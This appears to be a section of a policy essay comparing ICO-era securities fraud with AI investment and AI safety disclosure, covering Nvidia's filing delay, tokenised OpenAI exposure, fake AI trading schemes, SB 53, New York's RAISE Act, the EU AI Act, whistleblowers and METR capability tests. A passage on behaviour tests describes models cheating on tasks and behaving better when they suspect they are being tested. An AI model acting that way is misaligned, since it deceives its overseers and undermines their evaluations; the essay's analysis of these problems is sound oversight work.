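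Nvidia has a disclosure problem. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that the company admitted a material weakness in its late-filing notice, meaning a gap in its internal checks that could let a serious accounting error through. Nvidia blamed senior managers who had set a poor example and had not reported relationships as company policy required. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) adds that investors should no longer rely on the company's earlier assessments of its controls, or on its auditor's opinion about them. Nvidia has not said that its sales figures were wrong.

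The SEC is also looking into Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage, that its focus is not publicly clear, and that it may end without charges. It also reports that Nvidia had begun breaking down sales by the country of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, which removed Singapore from the list. Nobody has established that the inquiry concerns this change.

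The reporting rules worked in one respect. When Nvidia could not file the report due on 4 December, it had to say so and give a reason, whereas an ICO issuer in trouble could stop posting without explanation.

### Tokens tied to private AI companies

The closest match to an ICO in AI investment is a token that tracks the value of a private company. On 30 June 2025 the American broker Robinhood launched tokens linked to listed shares for customers in the European Union, and offered a giveaway of tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. Each eligible customer would get about €5 worth, from a pool of $1 million in OpenAI tokens and $500,000 in SpaceX tokens.

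Two days later, OpenAI said that the tokens were not OpenAI equity, that it had no partnership with Robinhood, and that it had not approved any transfer of its shares. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, conceded that the tokens were not technically equity but said they gave ordinary people exposure to private companies. The Bank of Lithuania, which supervises Robinhood's European business, asked the firm to explain how the tokens worked.

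A token holder had a contract with Robinhood, which had a stake in a pooled vehicle that had an interest in OpenAI. The holder had no vote and no claim on OpenAI. The token could lose value if OpenAI did badly, if Robinhood failed, or if OpenAI refused to recognise the vehicle's stake.

ICO buyers had a promise from the project named on the token, but OpenAI had promised these holders nothing. The holders could, however, identify the seller, a licensed firm that a regulator could question within days. Because the tokens were derivatives, they fell under the EU's long-standing rules for financial instruments rather than its new crypto regulation.

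Americans could not get these tokens. Hester Peirce, the SEC commissioner who had argued for lighter rules on token sales, said in July 2025 that "tokenized securities are still securities". A token that only follows the price of a share, without giving any right to it, may also count as a swap, and firms generally may not sell swaps to ordinary Americans unless the swaps are registered and trade on a national exchange. The 2017 issuers could at least argue that their tokens were not securities, but it is hard to see such an argument for a token whose whole purpose is to follow a company's value.

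### Fake AI trading platforms

Some frauds use AI to attract customers but have no AI company behind them. On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued over two supposed trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Their customers paid promoters directly, often in cryptocurrency, much as ICO buyers had.

According to Romero, the promoters who impersonated advisers on WhatsApp ran Cryptoaiml from August 2024 to March 2025. They claimed that their AI trading signals were 98% accurate and that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of members' trading risk. Customers saw balances rise on a dashboard, although no trading took place. When customers tried to withdraw, the promoters said the accounts were frozen and demanded more money to unlock them. According to Claims Journal, TSAI Pro's customers lost more than $2.5 million after renting "bots" that would supposedly trade for them.

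Within 14 days of incorporating, Cryptoaiml filed a Form D, the notice that private issuers send the SEC, and then showed the filing to customers as proof that the agency had certified it. The SEC does not check or approve these notices, and this one named an executive who apparently did not exist and carried a forged notarisation. In 2018 American Retail Group had falsely described its token sale as registered, but Cryptoaiml could point to a real document on the SEC's website. The SEC could reduce this risk at little cost by printing a plain warning across every Form D that it has not reviewed the offering.

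The lawsuit came 18 months after the scheme ended. By then about $12 million in cryptocurrency had left the country, and the complaints named only companies, so there was no individual to arrest or fine. In the ICO cases, too, buyers recovered money mainly when regulators acted before it was all gone. Prentice quotes the SEC's enforcement director as saying that AI has made scams much easier and cheaper to produce at scale, so a smaller staff may soon have many more of them to pursue.

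### Whether AI investment is a mania

People who think AI valuations are justified point first to sales. OpenAI takes in about $50 billion a year, and Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, brings in more cash than it spends. Anthropic also still had nearly all the money it had raised, so it could survive a bad year. Nvidia raised its revenue forecast in November because of strong demand for its chips. In 2017, by contrast, well-funded teams often had no working product a year after their coin offering.

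Sceptics point to how much the companies have promised to spend. Anthropic's IPO raised about $79 billion for the company before fees. Together with the $131 billion it already held, that would cover roughly a quarter of its $800 billion in computing commitments, and the rest has to come from future customers or investors. Its valuation had risen from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), although its growth slowed over the summer. Large technology companies were using up cash quickly as interest rates rose. Where suppliers finance their customers, the suppliers' own money partly funds some of the sales that optimists cite.

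The two sides often address different questions. Sales show that people want the product, and the sceptics mostly accept that, but whether the shares are worth their price depends on how fast sales grow. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 17 times its current yearly revenue. If the shares eventually traded at five times revenue, OpenAI would need sales of about $170 billion, more than three times today's, for those investors to break even. Two months without growth therefore matter much more at that price than they would at a lower one.

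Cisco, which made the equipment that ran much of the early internet, is a useful precedent for AI investment. Its shares peaked in March 2000 and did not close above that price again until December 2025. The internet transformed the economy, as predicted, but many people who bought Cisco shares because of that prediction still lost most of their money.

I think the sceptics have the better case on the prices of early October, but that the evidence on today's lower prices is much more balanced. Anthropic's first annual report, due by about the end of March 2027, will show whether its growth picked up after the summer. Until OpenAI registers its shares, outsiders will have to judge its growth from leaks.

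## Oversight of what developers say about AI capability and risk, 2024 to December 2026

Nearly everyone harmed by an ICO had bought tokens. A false statement about an AI model can also harm people who never invested, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using a model its developer called safe. Securities law mainly protects investors, so California, New York and the European Union have written separate rules on what developers must disclose about dangerous models. Officials can enforce those rules only if someone can check the developers' statements.

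### How claims about AI differ from ICO promises

An ICO white paper usually described software that did not exist, so buyers had nothing to test. Anybody can test a released AI model by giving it tasks and counting the failures. Outsiders have a much harder time checking claims about a model the developer uses only in-house, or about how the developer guards its models. This comparison is an inference from the two records, and the lawmakers and testers who work on AI do not generally make it.

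ICO promoters gained by exaggerating, but an AI developer gains both from exaggerating how useful a model is and from playing down how dangerous it is. The same ability can make a model both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps a bank's security team, but it also helps a thief. Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger too, because it makes their products sound powerful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused the company of hype and "doomerism".

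### A false safety statement that securities law could miss

Suppose a privately held developer publishes a safety report claiming that its new model gives no useful help to people planning cyberattacks. The developer's own tests found that it does help them. The funds that own the company's shares saw those results under a confidentiality agreement before they invested. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital.

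The report was false, but it deceived no investor, because the funds knew the truth when they bought. Rule 10b-5 covers fraud only "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a security. The hospital cannot sue under the rule, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that only buyers and sellers of the security can.

If the funds had not seen the tests, the SEC would still have to show that the statement was material to a reasonable investor, which depends on the danger to investors rather than to the hospital. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 million. If courts would make the developer pay at most $500 million, its shareholders' expected loss from damages is at most $500,000, which is trivial for a company worth $100 billion. A court might still find the statement material, because a scandal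 could cost shareholders much more than the damages.

The SEC would have a better case against a listed company, since thousands of people trade its shares on public information. Anthropic has been listed since November. Even in such a case, any money the SEC recovered would normally go to shareholders.

Other laws can fill part of the gap. On 15 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, which is still private. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September while investigating an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (California Attorney General, *As Part of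 Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest to an antifraud rule for AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

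*California SB 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

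A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company tells the public that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. If experts tested the model carefully and found nothing, the company is probably not liable, even if somebody later finds a way to get that help from the model. If the company ran only a few quick checks, it is probably liable, however sincerely its managers believed the claim. This standard seems close to the negligence standard under which the SEC settled with Presto, and a violation seems easier to prove than the knowing deceit at the centre of the Centra Tech case.

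Only the attorney general can sue over such statements, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and about 0.002% of OpenAI's current revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety would hurt more than the fine, but the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to be careful.

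A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to stop talking about it. Securities law has the same weakness, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the rule against misleading statements. SB 53 deals with much of the problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risk. But the objection still holds for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary and where a careless sentence could bring a lawsuit.

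Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These summaries matter because outsiders cannot test those models. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

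SB 53's high threshold for harm leaves a large gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, considers the omission a mistake. The incidents that developers must report include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these.

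### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, with a few important differences described in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main one is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the state could adjust its requirements as models change without passing another law.

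The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises compliance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
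|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| False statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk | Banned in similar terms | Fines for giving the Commission misleading information |
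| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's current sales would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. However, the EU's rule on misleading information covers only what developers tell regulators. A developer that lied in an advertisement but told the Commission the truth would not break that rule, though it might break consumer law.

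The two state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

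### Whistleblowers

The evidence in the SEC's AI-washing cases was in Nate's dashboard and Presto's internal messages. Outsiders rarely see such records, so regulators depend on employees who do.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about agreements that OpenAI had asked its staff to sign. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. In May, Vox had reported that departing employees who refused to sign such terms risked losing shares they had already earned.

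The complaint relied on an SEC rule that bans anyone, including private companies, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. The SEC did not have to show that Monolith had misled an investor, or that the agreements had silenced anyone.

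The rule protects only reports about possible violations of securities law. An employee at the hypothetical developer above, who knows that the safety report is false but that investors have seen the real tests, may have nothing to report to the SEC. SB 53 was partly meant for such a person. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

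SB 53's protection is also narrow because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a safety claim was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 offers no reward, while the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, which can compensate someone for a ruined career. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 that would protect reports of AI dangers as well as violations of law.

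### What tests of ability measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI ability. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each takes. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

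A developer could easily turn this independent test result into a misleading claim. "Our model can do three days' work by itself" is true of about half the model's attempts at a well-defined software problem. A customer who needs nine successes out of ten, or who has a vaguer problem, would find the model much less capable.

The 27-hour figure is also less exact than it looks, and the trend across models is much better evidence than any single model's score. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as those taking 30. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested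 the effect of uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

METR's newest tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as those in coding and mathematics, but this is harder when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from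 a bad one.

Buyers who compare models only on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can also miss differences that matter at work. Suppose two models get the same benchmark scores, but when a research group gives both of them tasks from its own work and its staff grade the results by hand, one averages 80% and the other 60%. An accountant who repeated the exercise might find a different gap or none, because the result depends on the graders' standards and the kind of work.

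Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. He criticises the extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and work inside a company is messier than a test. But the comparison is a good reason to distrust claims about a model's usefulness at work that rest only on benchmarks.

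### Tests of behaviour, and models that suspect them

A claim that a model is safe is partly about how it behaves when it isn't monitored. Suppose a tester puts three models in 20 situations where they could cheat on a task, and they cheat in 2%, 5% and 60% of runs. The third model is clearly the least trustworthy, but the ranking of the first two may depend on which situations the tester chose. A developer could also train its models not to cheat in situations like these.

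A deeper problem is that some models, while working through a test, write that they may be in one. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence. A developer could therefore honestly report a perfect score and still give the public very little information about how the model normally behaves.

Centra Tech's founders deliberately tampered with the reviews and the token price that a wary buyer might have checked. An AI model, by contrast, can distort its own test results without anybody at the company intending it. This contrast is an inference, and it means that a safety statement may be false even though nobody lied.

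Testers can learn more if the developer gives them internal access. METR spent time at Anthropic to assess how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had secured the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material, so readers know how far they have to trust METR's judgment.

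AI evaluators have no liability comparable to that of auditors, who can be sued if the accounts they certify for a share offering are materially wrong. Anthropic's policy proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to have an independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. ICO issuers paid the trackers that listed them, which suggests that a market in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators would develop the same conflict of interest.

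### Fraud cases, disclosure and approval

Fraud liability puts little burden on honest developers and needs no new agency, but it applies only after a false statement has caused harm. A court can order refunds to token buyers, but it has no similar remedy for an attack on a hospital. In the ICO cases, the SEC mostly acted 13 to 20 months after a sale ended. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow between 12-fold and 47-fold in that time. A case that took as long would probably concern a model that its developer had already replaced several times.

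Mandatory disclosure works earlier and gives outsiders a statement to test. However, a developer can disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway, just as a company may lawfully sell shares in a hopeless business. Allowing the share sale is defensible because the buyer chooses the risk, but the people a dangerous model could hurt have not chosen it.

Approval before release solves that problem but gives officials much more power. It is closer to the old state securities laws, which let officials refuse offerings they thought unfair, than to the 1933 Act. This parallel is also an inference.

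A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

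A secret standard is a poor way to approve AI models. Token issuers complained in 2018 that they had to work out the SEC's policy from its lawsuits, but they could read those lawsuits. AI developers have little to read about how officials decide, and the public cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could release their models if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute also suggested that, with only about five leading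 developers, government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

Amodei wants to go further than the June order. At the time he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

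- regular risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside companies with access like that of employees
- a speed limit on AI that builds better AI
- government power to slow or block risky training

The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's rate of growth, time horizons lengthen by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. The wait would be useful to evaluators, but short compared with the months that METR or a government might need to investigate a surprise.

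Critics object to who is making the proposal as much as to its contents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators more easily than a new rival can. But the waiting period would most constrain whoever has the strongest model and give competitors time to catch up. From the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

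The industry's current commitments are much looser. In late September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But if a company announces that it follows the accord when it does not, it has made a false statement of present fact, which a regulator could pursue as deception.

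Requiring approval before release is probably best limited to a narrow set of cases. Most false claims about AI concern products that perform worse than advertised, and fraud and consumer law can handle those. Blocking a release makes sense where tests show that a model could help cause deaths on a large scale, because no later penalty would undo the harm. Officials would need published criteria, a deadline they have the staff to meet, and a court that could review their decision.

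### Whether developers could move

ICO issuers could change their legal home with little more than paperwork, yet the evidence that many did so is weak. Moving would be much harder for an AI developer, which needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and specialised staff. A one-gigawatt data centre costs at least $50 billion and cannot be moved to another country. No study has yet measured relocation by AI developers, so the comparison with ICOs is an inference from these requirements.

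Moving its computers abroad would not put a developer beyond the US government's control. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and a foreign site that uses them may need an American licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could use the same kind of law against an AI model. The SEC had no comparable power over Telegram and needed a court order to stop it from delivering Grams.

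Developers also need customers, and some laws apply wherever the customers are. The EU's duties cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, including foreign companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days said it had no plans to leave. The reach of the American state laws is less certain. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, New York's law covers only activities within the state, while California's may apply outside California.

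A developer can avoid a rule without relocating. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. A company can also keep its strongest model in-house, where release rules do not apply, and use it for research. Regulating only public releases gives developers a reason to do this, which makes SB 53's quarterly summaries and Amodei's embedded evaluators more important.

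Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much easier to move than data centres. They fit on a few disks, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them across borders and run them, and no court can recall them. This suggests a parallel with the problem Judge Castel faced with Telegram's Grams, which he could still stop because Telegram had not delivered them yet. A regulator who wants to control weights likewise has to act before their release.

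Companies can also seek a lighter law at home, which is cheaper than moving. A single federal standard could replace the rules in both California and New York. Anthropic supports overriding state law only if Congress adopts a federal regime at least as strict, according to The Decoder.
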